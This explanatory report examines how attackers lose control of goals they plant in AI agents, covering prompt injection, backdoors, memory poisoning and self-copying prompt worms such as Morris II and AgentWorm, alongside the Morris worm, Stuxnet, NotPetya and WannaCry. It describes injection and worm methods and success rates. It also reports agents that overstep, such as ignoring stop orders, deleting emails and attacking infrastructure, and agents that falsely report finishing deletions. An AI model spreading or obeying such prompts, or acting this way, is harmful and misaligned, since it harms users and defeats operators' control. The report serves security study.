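# Attackers losing control of the goals they implant in AI agents

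## What does it mean for an attacker to lose control of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and permissions, which let it act over many steps instead of only answering questions. People use agents to sort email, write and run code, make bookings and search the web. Every agent works towards a goal that someone has given it. An attacker can insert a harmful goal into another person's agent, or build an agent for a harmful purpose. Either way, the agent picks its own steps, so it may spread further than the attacker intended, do more than the attacker wanted, or keep running when the attacker would like it to stop.

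### The agent and its harness

In the glossary to its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an agent as software that takes self-directed actions in service of a larger, "externally-specified goal". That definition does not require the goal to come from the right person.

An AI agent works in a loop. A language model takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, reads the output, runs any tool the output calls for (such as opening a web page or sending an email), adds the result to the text and returns everything to the model for the next step. The harness also supplies the model's instructions, stores the memory that carries over between sessions, and holds the passwords and permissions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites an example from the documentation of a coding tool by the AI company Anthropic,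 in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The word "harness" has no agreed definition yet. Some authors use "scaffold" for what exists before the agent starts and "harness" for what then runs it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that the two do not stay separate in practice and uses "harness" for both.

The harm a hidden rule can cause depends heavily on the agent's harness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that the same rule might produce nothing worse than suspicious text in a chat window, but destroy data if the harness provides a command line and cloud credentials.

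In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig says that people supply the goal and the means while the agent works out how to reach the goal, so every gap in the instructions leaves room for interpretation. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes experiments in which agents on routine tasks carried out offensive cyber operations against the infrastructure they were working in, with no attacker or adversarial prompt. If an agent can overshoot its owner's goal, there is no obvious reason why it should keep closer to an attacker's.

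### Four ways to give an agent a goal

Attackers can alter the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. By poisoning the training data or offering others a doctored model, they can build in a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. Matsuoka writes this as a policy with two branches, one malicious and one benign. NIST notes that backdoors can survive both later training by the model's adopters and additional safety training. Altering the weights is easier with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

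They can also plant instructions in the agent's memory or configuration (its saved notes, startup instructions, tool descriptions or add-ons) without changing the weights. The harness reloads these in later sessions, so an instruction can lie dormant for a long time before anything activates it. Cleanup is awkward because, as Matsuoka observes, deleting the email used to plant a note does not delete the note, and replacing the model does not remove a malicious add-on.

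Attackers can also hijack an agent through its input. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads, which the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel, a flaw that NIST compares to the one behind decades-old attacks on databases. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is often the user. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, analyses a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model. A patient attacker may need only one, but one success per model is a low bar, and the models differed sharply in how many attacks got through.

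An injected instruction, such as one in an email, normally disappears when the session ends, but it persists if the agent saves it to memory. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) sorts injections along nine dimensions, one of which is whether the attack is a one-off or persists in memory.

Finally, attackers can launch their own agent instead of hijacking one. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec captured such an agent's instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent with about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including scanning for targets, stealing credentials and reinfecting machines. The attacker's harness was designed to run the agent on other people's models,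 at their expense, and to jailbreak those models with layered instructions that override their safety controls. The honeypot did not execute the tools, so the captured instructions don't show what the agent would have done.

Other publications use finer categories. For instance, the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) gives poisoned tools and poisoned memory separate headings. Some publications leave out the attacker's own agent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), for example, asks for evidence on the security of agents and expressly excludes their misuse for cyberattacks.

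Some of these attacks copy themselves. A worm is malware that copies itself from one system to another without human help. NIST describes an email version, in which a message instructs the model reading it to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list. This is a self-copying prompt, an injected instruction that makes each agent reading it pass the instruction on. An AI-driven worm is more complex, because it uses a language model to decide how to attack each new computer. The one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) used a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

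### Who has control to lose

The developer trains the model, and the operator is the person or organisation that legitimately runs the agent. The attacker gives an agent a harmful goal without the consent of the people it affects, and the victim is whoever is harmed. NIST notes that when an injection comes in through a web page or an email, the victim is often the user of the hijacked system. With an agent like the one Symantec found, the victims also include the strangers whose models it uses for its reasoning.

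Matsuoka notes that the attacker who plants a hidden rule need not be the one who later triggers it. If an outsider learns the trigger for someone else's backdoor, the attacker who planted it has lost control to another attacker. That seems closer to theft than to an agent escaping human control, because a person still directs the behaviour.

When an attacker hijacks an AI agent, the operator loses at least some control to the attacker, though the agent may also go on doing its ordinary work. The attacker may then lose control too. Existing threat models tend to treat such a case as either a deliberate attack or an agent acting on its own. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates worms that people deploy deliberately from agents that replicate on their own initiative. NIST lists attacks on models and planted backdoors separately from uncompromised models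 that misbehave. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting loss of control from public information, defines its power-seeking agent as one that escapes its developer's control, and counts model theft among the ways this can happen. But a thief may have firm control of a stolen model, so escape from the developer and escape from the attacker need different terms. *Signals in the Noise* also mentions hybrids, including semi-autonomous agents that operate across several platforms with no single party overseeing the whole. A hijacked agent that nobody directs any longer would be a hybrid of this sort.

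### Where it spreads, what it does, whether it stops

An attacker can lose control over where the agent spreads, what it does, or whether it stops. These categories are this report's own, not a standard classification. They are useful because an attacker can lose one kind of control without losing the others, which is easiest to see in a hypothetical example.

The accounts clerk at Alder Timber, a small company, has an email agent. An attacker who wants Alder's invoices, perhaps to forge convincing ones later, sends the clerk a message with an injected instruction to collect the company's invoices and forward them to an outside address. The agent complies. Control of the agent has passed from Alder to the attacker, who has not yet lost it.

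Suppose first that the instruction also tells the agent to pass the message on to colleagues at Alder, since they hold invoices too. One colleague's agent mistakes a supplier for a colleague, the supplier's agent makes a similar mistake, and within a week agents at two hundred firms are looking for Alder's invoices. The attacker has lost control only of how far the message spreads. The agents otherwise do exactly what the attacker asked and nothing more, and each checks a web page the attacker controls before it acts, so the attacker could stop them all with one edit. The spread still matters to the attacker, because any of those firms could notice the attack.

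If the agent does not copy itself but the web page remains, the attacker can still lose control. In this case, one agent is working in one mailbox. Last year's invoices turn out to be in an accounting system that the agent cannot open, and the attacker expected it to give up there. Instead, it resets the clerk's password, gets in and downloads everything, which locks the clerk out and sets off an alarm. The agent has not spread and would stop if told to, but the attacker has lost control over its conduct, and this time its excessive actions ruin the attacker's own plan.

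Something like this may already have happened in practice. *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, describes a session observed by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A model tried to exploit a vulnerability, failed, judged the target to be of little value and looked for a better one, though no human had asked it to change targets. This counts as conduct rather than spread, because the model went after a different victim without copying itself there. But the article is a second-hand summary of a single session, and an attacker willing to accept any victim might have welcomed the change.

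In the last version, the agent stays in the clerk's mailbox and collects only invoices. The attacker's instruction is now stored in the agent's memory, there is no web page to check, and the agent sends out the new invoices every Monday. A month later, the attacker learns that the police are watching the receiving address and wants to stop the deliveries, but can't, because Alder's new mail filter blocks the attacker's messages and the attacker never had a login. Alder could stop the deliveries in a minute by clearing the agent's memory, if anyone there knew about them. So an attacker can be unable to stop an agent that its operator could still stop easily.

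Owners can also lose control of their agents. Il Foglio reports that an agent belonging to Summer Yue, who heads alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, deleted hundreds of her emails and kept going after she sent stop orders from her phone. She had to rush to her computer and shut the process down by hand. An attacker who has hijacked a stranger's agent can't do the same, because they don't have physical access to the owner's computer.

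Real cases will probably mix the three kinds of loss, and losing control of an agent's spread is the most likely to also leave the attacker unable to stop it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that there is "no single off switch" once an agent starts replicating away from the infrastructure it began on. In the first version of the Alder story, only the web page lets the attacker stop the agent after losing control of its spread, and if the attacker loses access to that page, both kinds of control are lost.

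### Plain failure, and harm the attacker accepted

An agent that does too little is not out of control. If the Alder agent forwards three invoices out of forty and reports that it has finished, the attacker merely has a poor tool. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how agents go wrong, found agents doing this kind of thing, reporting that they had deleted confidential information when the underlying data was still accessible. The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI's AI agents go 'rogue'?* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers often distinguish a capability failure, in which a system cannot complete its task, from an alignment failure, in which it completes the task in a way that conflicts with human expectations. Lost control over conduct resembles an alignment failure, with the attacker's expectations in place of the developer's. The two failures can also occur together. An agent that wipes the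 mailbox while searching for invoices has failed at its task, but it is out of control because it has also done something the attacker never wanted.

Harm that the attacker foresaw and accepted is harder to exclude, because that depends on what the attacker intended. A million inboxes infected by NIST's email worm would be a success for an author who wanted it to spread as far as possible, but a loss of control for one who meant it for a single company, even though the prompt and the infections would be identical. Similarly, the attackers behind the agent that Symantec captured allowed it to take 100,000 actions without approval and ordered it to reinfect machines, so a long, sprawling run would not by itself show that they had lost control.

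Showing that an attacker lost control of an agent requires some record of what the attacker intended. In experiments, researchers can write down the goal and its limits before they start. Investigators of real attacks mostly have to infer the intent from the attacker's instructions, if they managed to capture them, or otherwise from the damage.

An attacker may deliberately build an agent with no means of stopping it, and this case is hard to classify even with perfect records. The attacker has lost no control they wanted to keep. But if nobody else can stop the agent either, whether this counts as loss of control depends on whose control the definition covers.

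## How have attackers lost control of ordinary malware?

Attackers lost control of self-copying programs long before those programs contained language models. The best documented case is the Morris worm of 1988. Programmers at several universities took its code apart within days, and its author, Robert Tappan Morris, later stood trial, so there is unusually good evidence of what the worm did and what he intended. Some earlier worms, which researchers at the Xerox PARC laboratory built between 1979 and 1981 to do useful work across a network, also escaped during tests, as Spafford noted in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988).

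### One copy in seven

Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling on his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how inadequate computer network security was. His worm had four ways into a computer: a bug in the program that handled email, a bug in a service for looking up other users, a feature that let some machines log in to others without a password, and password guessing. He released it on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

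The Morris worm carried no destructive code. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* found that it deleted no files except its own and did not send stolen passwords back to Morris. He wanted it to spread widely without being noticed, so it had to use very little of each machine's processing time, which meant running only one copy per machine.

The worm therefore checked whether a computer already had a copy, and did not copy itself if the computer answered yes. But an administrator could defeat that check by programming a clean computer to answer yes. To get round this, the court explains, Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes.

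The code worked slightly differently from the court's description. Seeley and Spafford both found that a new copy was already running when it checked for another copy, and that it had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check. A copy that skipped was "immortal", because it never again took part in reducing the number of copies on that machine. If the new copy did check and found another, a random choice between the two determined which one marked itself to quit.

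Either way, about one in seven repeat infections leaves an extra copy on the computer, so 70 repeat infections leave about 10 extra copies and 700 leave about 100. The rule slows the build-up by a factor of seven but doesn't limit it, so the number of copies depends on how often infected machines reinfect each other. Morris greatly underestimated that rate. He also expected people to shut down their computers every week or two, which would have cleared out the copies, but the copies piled up within hours.

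Machines were constantly reinfected partly because a new copy had no record of where its parent had been. It attacked the parent's machine, and the machines of the parent's other offspring, as if they were new targets. Seeley estimated that even a copy that lost the draw and marked itself to quit ran for at least another quarter of an hour and attacked at least eight more machines before stopping.

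The check was also unreliable. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) showed that if several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other, most of them could fail the exchange and become immortal by accident. The same could happen when a machine was too slow to answer in time, so the limit worked less well as a machine became busier.

Seeley, who worked at the University of Utah, logged what this did to his department's main computer. The worm got in at 8:49 pm Pacific time, when the computer's load, roughly the number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2. The load reached 5 by 9:21 and 16 by 10:01. At 10:06, 77 minutes after the worm got in, the machine reached its limit of 100 active processes and nobody could use it. An administrator killed the worms at 10:20, but by 10:41 reinfection had pushed the load to 27.

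Immortal copies alone probably can't explain those 77 minutes. Since only one in seven repeat infections produced an immortal copy, filling 100 slots would have taken around 700 repeat infections, or nine a minute. Much of the load probably came from copies that were set to quit but were still finishing their work. If so, the one-in-seven rule was only part of Morris's mistake.

### A warning that arrived too late

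Morris soon saw that the worm was copying itself much faster than he had expected. He couldn't call it off, because the code gave him no way to send commands to the copies. He had also made the worm hard for anyone else to kill by disguising its process names and scrambling its text. He could only tell the victims how to stop it.

He contacted a friend at Harvard, and at 3:34 am Eastern time on 3 November an anonymous message went out to a mailing list for network administrators. Andy Sudduth of Harvard later acknowledged posting it. The message gave good advice, including a fix for the flaw in the user lookup service, which nobody else had yet identified as far as Eichin and Rochlis knew. The Berkeley team fighting the worm posted its own fix nearly nineteen hours later.

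Hardly anyone saw the message in time. The Second Circuit attributes the delay to a clogged network. Seeley says, more specifically, that administrators had shut down a mail gateway on the route to combat the worm. The routing record that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce shows the message reaching MIT at 5:59 am on 5 November, about 50 hours after Sudduth posted it, although the delays given in their text add up to much less. They call the decision to cut off mail a serious mistake, because the worm had other ways in and the administrators needed the information. By the time the message arrived, most sites had removed the worm on their own. The US General Accounting Office told Congress that this took two days, and that the worm had reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers on the internet, apparently without permanent damage (GAO (1989)).

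### What Morris intended, and what the law required

People who had read the worm's code disagreed about how much of this was accidental. Spafford concluded that the author had deliberately designed the worm to infect as many machines as possible and to resist attempts to stop it. But he took the weak limits on its growth as a sign that the author had misunderstood how it would spread, not that he didn't care. Seeley, who was not inclined to call the author innocent, thought the careless bugs could mean that an unfinished version had been released by accident. He also thought the weak limits could be a deliberate compromise between spreading fast and staying hidden.

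Cornell's inquiry found that Morris had shown "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences, as Meredith reported in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (1989). The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* noted that the panel could only speculate about his reasons because he had declined, on his lawyer's advice, to speak to it.

The appeal court's later account supports the view that he miscalculated. According to the court, Morris wanted the worm to spread widely, and it did, though faster than he planned. He lost control of how heavily it loaded each machine, and he couldn't stop it. He seems to have tested how the worm broke into machines but not how its copies would build up across a network. Eichin and Rochlis describe mail logs at Cornell that show someone trying out the email attack from 19 October onwards, but Spafford doubted that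 anyone had tested the whole program. Testing a break-in on one target machine wouldn't have revealed the build-up of copies.

The courts had to decide whether the government needed to prove that Morris intended to cause damage. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby damaged information or prevented its authorised use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, so the government had to prove that he meant to lock people out of their machines. A Senate report supported his reading, as it described the provision as aimed at people who intentionally damage data.

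The government replied that "intentionally" applied only to the access, because a comma separated the access from the damage. The Second Circuit didn't think the comma was decisive and relied more on the law's history. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the access. The court held that the government had to prove that Morris meant to gain unauthorised access, but not that he meant any harm.

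Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authority, since he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this too, partly because he had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account. It upheld his conviction. The trial court had sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

So an attacker's surprise at the damage was no defence to this charge. The holding covers only the 1986 wording, which Congress has since rewritten. The court also did not decide whether Morris ever controlled the damage, because it could hold him responsible either way.

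### Stuxnet, NotPetya and WannaCry

Three later worms make it easier to distinguish the different kinds of lost control, though their attackers' intentions are all harder to establish than Morris's.

Stuxnet, a worm that came to light in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it. The attackers kept control of what it sabotaged but not of how far it spread. They had designed it to interfere only with industrial controllers set up like those at Natanz, to infect no more than three computers from any one USB stick, and to stop spreading after a fixed date in 2012. Symantec still counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Almost none of the infected computers controlled a centrifuge, and on the rest the worm did nothing except copy itself.

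The attackers may instead have accepted the spread in advance. Officials told David Sanger of the New York Times in 2012 that a programming error had let the worm out of the plant on an engineer's computer. But researchers at the security company Kaspersky later traced the known outbreaks to five Iranian companies outside the plant, which suggests that the attackers infected the plant's suppliers on purpose and relied on them to carry the worm in. If so, they chose a route that involved infecting computers elsewhere.

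NotPetya's attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program in June 2017. It spread from there through company networks, posing as ransomware but scrambling computers beyond recovery. Unlike Stuxnet, it did not check whether it had reached the right target, so it did the same damage abroad to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* puts the worldwide cost at over $10 billion. The victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk and the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The American and British governments blame the Russian military, which would make Rosneft an unlikely target. Russia denies responsibility.

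The attackers may have wanted some of the damage outside Ukraine. Craig Williams of the technology company Cisco told Wired in 2018 that the attack was a warning to anyone doing business in Ukraine. The attackers could have welcomed the damage to Western companies and merely put up with the damage to Rosneft, in which case very little of the damage outside Ukraine shows a loss of control.

In May 2017, the ransomware worm WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Each copy first tried to contact a particular web address and shut down if it got a reply. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the code, found that nobody had registered it, and registered it himself to track the infections. He learned afterwards that this had stopped most of the outbreak, though it did not restore computers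 the worm had already encrypted.

Analysts disagree about why the attackers included the address. They may have meant it as an off switch or as a way to avoid study, since some of the isolated systems in which researchers run malware answer requests to any address, and an answer would have kept the worm inactive. Either way, the attackers lost control of when the worm stopped, because anyone who read the code could stop it by registering the address.

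### What fixed code could not do

All four worms followed only the instructions their creators had written, though the creators misjudged or accepted many of the consequences. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* points out that older worms carry a fixed set of break-in methods chosen at design time, so patching those flaws has been enough to interrupt them. The Morris worm ran on two makes of computer, but its attack on the user lookup service worked on only one of them. Spafford asked three graduate students at Purdue to write the missing version, and they did it in under three hours, but the worm had no ability to write it itself. Ohio State University escaped entirely because all its known machines were of types the worm couldn't infect. Administrators elsewhere found that they could block the worm by creating a directory with a particular name, because it couldn't switch to a different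 name.

The worm also could not reinterpret its aim. If it guessed the password of a machine's chief administrator, it treated that account like any other, whereas a human intruder would have taken over the machine. Similarly, Stuxnet could not switch to other machinery when it found no centrifuges.

The limits were fixed as well. Every copy of Morris's worm had the same one-in-seven limit, and no copy of Stuxnet could postpone the date on which it stopped spreading. Morris's limit failed because he had made a mistake, which anyone with the code could find. By midday on 4 November, less than two days after the release, MIT announced that its programmers and Berkeley's had completely disassembled the worm. They could then work out everything that any copy would ever be able to do, which would not be true of an AI-driven worm.

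## Can a self-copying prompt spread beyond its author's control?

Unlike the Morris worm, which carried the code it needed to break into a machine, a self-copying prompt is only text and relies on agents that already read messages, save them and write new ones. That makes it easier to create, but every copy has to pass through somebody else's language model, which may follow the text, ignore it or reword it, so the author may not know what later agents will do with it.

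### How the text gets from one agent to the next

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) introduced an early self-copying prompt called Morris II. It targeted email assistants that keep a searchable database of past messages. When the user wants to write an email, the assistant finds the stored messages most similar to the task and gives them to the model as background, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

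The attacker sends an email containing a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the text, and a harmful task. The user's assistant stores the email automatically, so nobody has to click on anything. When the user later asks for a draft on a similar subject, the assistant retrieves the poisoned email along with ordinary ones. If the assistant follows the instructions, it copies the prompt and private details from the ordinary emails into the draft. The user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the process repeats.

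Cohen and colleagues define such a prompt by what the model does to it. Call the jailbreak j, the copying instruction r and the harmful task m. The prompt copies itself if the model G turns any text containing them into new text that still contains them:

G(… j r m …) → … j r m p …

Here p is the result of the harmful task, such as a list of stolen details, and the dots are ordinary text that can differ each time. One assistant's output can then be the next assistant's input, for as many steps as j, r and m remain in the text.

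The attacker only needs to send the first message, but can't decide when the second one goes out, because the prompt stays in the database until the user writes about something similar. In the first version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues also built a faster variant, in which the assistant chose its next action from the model's output, so a suitable prompt could make it forward the message as soon as it arrived.

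### Morris II and Prompt Infection

The team tested the first version of Morris II, which worked with text and images, on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and the open model LLaVA. The victims were virtual machines on the researchers' laptops, holding the researchers' own emails. The revised version used emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and one in every five generated emails compromised a new assistant. According to Matsuoka, this test drew on 2,000 messages from 20 employees and followed the prompt for 20 hops from one assistant to the next. The prompt kept copying itself and doing its task almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If that means 64% of chains were still working at the twentieth hop, about 2% of the remaining chains failed at each hop.

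In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied teams of agents inside one application rather than separate users' assistants. One agent reads a document or web page, and the others summarise, edit, query a database or write code. Their self-copying prompt gave each role a different job. To steal data, for instance, it instructed the database agent to add records to the prompt. When the prompt reached an agent that could run code, that agent sent the records out.

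They tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 360 pairs of user requests and attacks. When every agent could see the whole conversation, the copying instruction raised the attack's success against GPT-4o by only about 14%. It mattered far more when each agent saw only part of the conversation. A prompt without the instruction then often failed to spread past the second agent, while the self-copying prompt continued to spread, with a success rate about 20% lower than under full visibility. In data thefts involving more than three agents, however, the prompt that didn't copy itself did about 8% better on average, probably because having to reproduce the prompt gave agents another chance to make a mistake.

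Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of GPT-4o agents who talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The prompt reached all 10 agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 20 in the next smallest by turn 6.3. Doubling the population added less than two turns, as one would expect when each newly infected agent can infect others.

This result depended on the prompt manipulating a score for how important the model judged each memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by that score. Without the manipulation, the prompt could still pass between agents, but they forgot it so quickly that the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. So a small change in how agents manage their memory determined whether the prompt infected the whole town or died out, and an attacker usually can't see how a stranger's agent manages its memory.

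### AgentWorm and the agents that save their own instructions

Both 2024 studies used applications that the researchers had built. In *AgentWorm* (2026), first titled *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues attacked an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw agents run for long periods, join group chats and can use a computer's command line. Each agent loads a configuration file when it starts and treats the contents as trusted instructions, but it can also edit that file.

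The worm gets an agent to write the prompt into its own configuration in two places. One entry makes the agent carry out the harmful task whenever it starts, and the other makes it pass on the prompt whenever it is active in a shared channel. The researchers tried three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from a web address the attacker controls. They also tried three routes from one agent to the next: a link to a web page, a malicious add-on in a public marketplace, and the prompt's own text in the chat.

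They ran each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials. A trial succeeded only if the new agent saved the prompt, did the harmful task after a restart and then passed the prompt on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, with rates by model ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. These rates allow for up to three attempts on each victim, of up to eight turns each. On the first attempt alone, the rates were 22% for Kimi-K2.5 and 62% for MiniMax-M2.5.

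The team also followed 90 chains of infection, stopping each after five hops at most.

| Route to the next agent | Trials that succeeded | Average chain length (maximum 5) | Success at each hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| Marketplace add-on | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
| Prompt text in the chat | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

Because of the cap, the first two averages are a poor measure of how far the worm would have spread. In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times, and no agent removed the prompt from the configuration file.

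In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), Zha and Wang examined three open-source frameworks, which they left unnamed while the maintainers worked on fixes. Many agents run on a schedule, each time reading a file of task notes to check whether anything needs doing. If a self-copying prompt gets into those notes, the agent rereads it at every scheduled run, without any new message. The prompt then spreads as fast as the schedule allows, which Zha and Wang think could mean minutes.

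In each framework, one message infected a chain of three agents with no human involvement. The same happened in a chat shared by agents on different frameworks, although the researchers had not adapted the prompt to each one. They report that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash complied 100% of the time, over one hop and over several. But both are small models that were already old by 2026, and the results don't include the number of trials, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the 100% figure.

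### Does the instruction change as agents copy it?

A self-copying prompt can spread beyond its author's control, though measurements of this are limited. Lee and Tiwari counted incomplete copies as one type of failure and found fewer of them with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the infection better overall, but largely because it more often did nothing or made errors. GPT-4o's infections failed mostly because the model ignored the prompt. When it complied, it copied the prompt more accurately and carried out the harmful task better, so a more capable model may give the attacker more faithful copies.

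Zhang and colleagues saw the prompt's wording change as agents passed it along as chat text. Its claim to authority weakened with each hop, from a coordinator's order to a peer's suggestion, and its instructions became vaguer. This happened even though the infected agent asked each new victim to repeat back what it had saved and corrected any differences. The wording stayed the same when the prompt spread through the web page or the add-on, because every victim got the same file from the same place.

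Zha and Wang tried to design prompts that would not drift. They used one model to write candidate prompts, a second to summarise and paraphrase them as ordinary agents might, and a third to judge whether the result would still persist, spread and do its task. The resulting prompts kept more of their intent than ordinary ones, even where the exact wording was lost. Zha and Wang report this only as a trend, without figures.

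All of this evidence concerns whether a copy still works. None of the four teams set out to measure whether a changed copy behaves differently from the original, for example by collecting other data or targeting other victims. Such a change would matter most to an author trying to keep control, and nobody seems to have tested for it. The drift that Zhang and colleagues describe made the prompt weaker, which is somewhat reassuring, but they were tracking how well it spread and not looking for new behaviour.

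Suppose the attacker in the Alder Timber example had told the clerk's agent to pass the message on to colleagues "at Alder only". If an agent summarises the message and drops those three words, the copy can spread just as well but is no longer limited to Alder. It would then reach more agents than a faithful copy could, so selection might favour copies without the limit.

### When an outbreak keeps itself going

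Whether a prompt spreads widely depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. Each generation of infections tends to be larger than the last if R is above one, and the generations shrink until the outbreak ends if R is below one. When R is below one, a single infection leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infections, counting itself. That is 2 infections if R is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. An attacker who wanted a small outbreak would have to aim for an R below one, but if R were close to one, a slight misjudgement could make the outbreak many times larger than intended.

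The experiments give only part of the reproduction number. An assistant infected with Morris II compromised one new assistant for every five emails it generated. The reproduction number would therefore exceed one if a typical user sent more than five emails to uninfected assistants before something removed the prompt. That depends on people's habits rather than on anything the attacker wrote.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the number for AgentWorm by assuming that each agent meets five others in every round of contact and multiplying that by the success rate, which gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. These are the new infections each infected agent causes per round, so an agent that stayed infected for several rounds would cause more. In their model of 40,000 agents, if operators clean up 5% of the infected agents each round, the infection settles at around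 95% of the population or slightly more. If they clean up half, it still settles at between 37% and 58%.

But the projection assumes five contacts per round. With one contact per round and half the infections cleaned up, the worm dies out in the same model. Nobody has measured how many other agents a real OpenClaw agent exchanges messages with.

A worm can keep spreading even if most of its individual chains of infection soon end. If the chat version of AgentWorm succeeds at 74% of hops, only about 5% of chains would survive ten hops, but an agent with five contacts would infect 3.7 of them on average, so the outbreak would grow. The success rate would probably fall in later generations as the prompt's wording drifts, but the chain tests covered at most five hops, so they can't show how far.

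A single average also hides differences between agents. Matsuoka illustrates this with two classes of agent. Networked agents can write messages and shared files. More isolated agents can write less freely but still read some of what the networked ones produce. He invented the numbers to show the mechanism. Each row gives the new infections that one infected agent causes before someone removes it.

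| Infected agent | New networked infections | New isolated infections |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within either class alone, the infection dies out, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below one. Now start with 100 infected networked agents and let the classes mix:

1. The 100 agents infect 75 networked and 40 isolated agents, 115 in all.
2. Those 75 networked agents infect about 56 more of their own kind, and the 40 isolated agents infect another 22 networked ones, making 78. By the same reasoning there are 30 + 18 = 48 new isolated infections. The total is 126.
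3. Another round gives 85 networked and 53 isolated infections, or 138.

Each generation is now about 9% larger than the one before. The exact growth factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, also called its spectral radius. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it is

(a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)) / 2

With Matsuoka's numbers, this is (1.20 + √0.97) / 2 = 1.092. When a and d are both below one, the result exceeds one exactly when bc is greater than (1 − a)(1 − d). Here bc is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375, so infections that cross from one class to the other and back are enough to sustain the outbreak.

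Matsuoka then supposes that operators restrict messages between agents, protect their saved state and remove infections faster. The top row falls to 0.35 and 0.08 and the bottom row to 0.10 and 0.12, which lowers the growth factor to 0.381. A hundred infections would lead to 43, then 17, then 6. The controls don't have to block every infection, as long as they keep the growth factor below 1.

The example also shows how testing could mislead an attacker. Someone who tried the prompt many times on a private set of networked agents would measure a reproduction number of about 0.75. Some outbreaks would stop at once and others would last a while, but all would die out, after about four infections on average. The same prompt would tend to keep spreading if released among a mixture of agents. With a reproduction number of 1.092, growth would be slow, taking about eight generations to double, and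 a small outbreak could still die out by chance. Morris made a comparable mistake when he apparently tested his break-ins but not how the copies would build up.

### What the author can still change after release

Morris could not send his worm new instructions, and an attacker who released Morris II would be in the same position. The prompt's text is fixed once the first email goes out, and later copies go to whomever the victims write to. The stolen details, Matsuoka adds, went to other people along the chain rather than back to the attacker, who might not even learn where the prompt had gone.

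In Prompt Infection, the prompt's author can plan where the copying stops. In the attacks other than data theft, the last agent in the team was instructed to leave the prompt out of its answer, which hid the attack from the user and also stopped the copying. This only works in a team with a known last agent. The simulated town had none, and the prompt spread until there were no agents left to infect.

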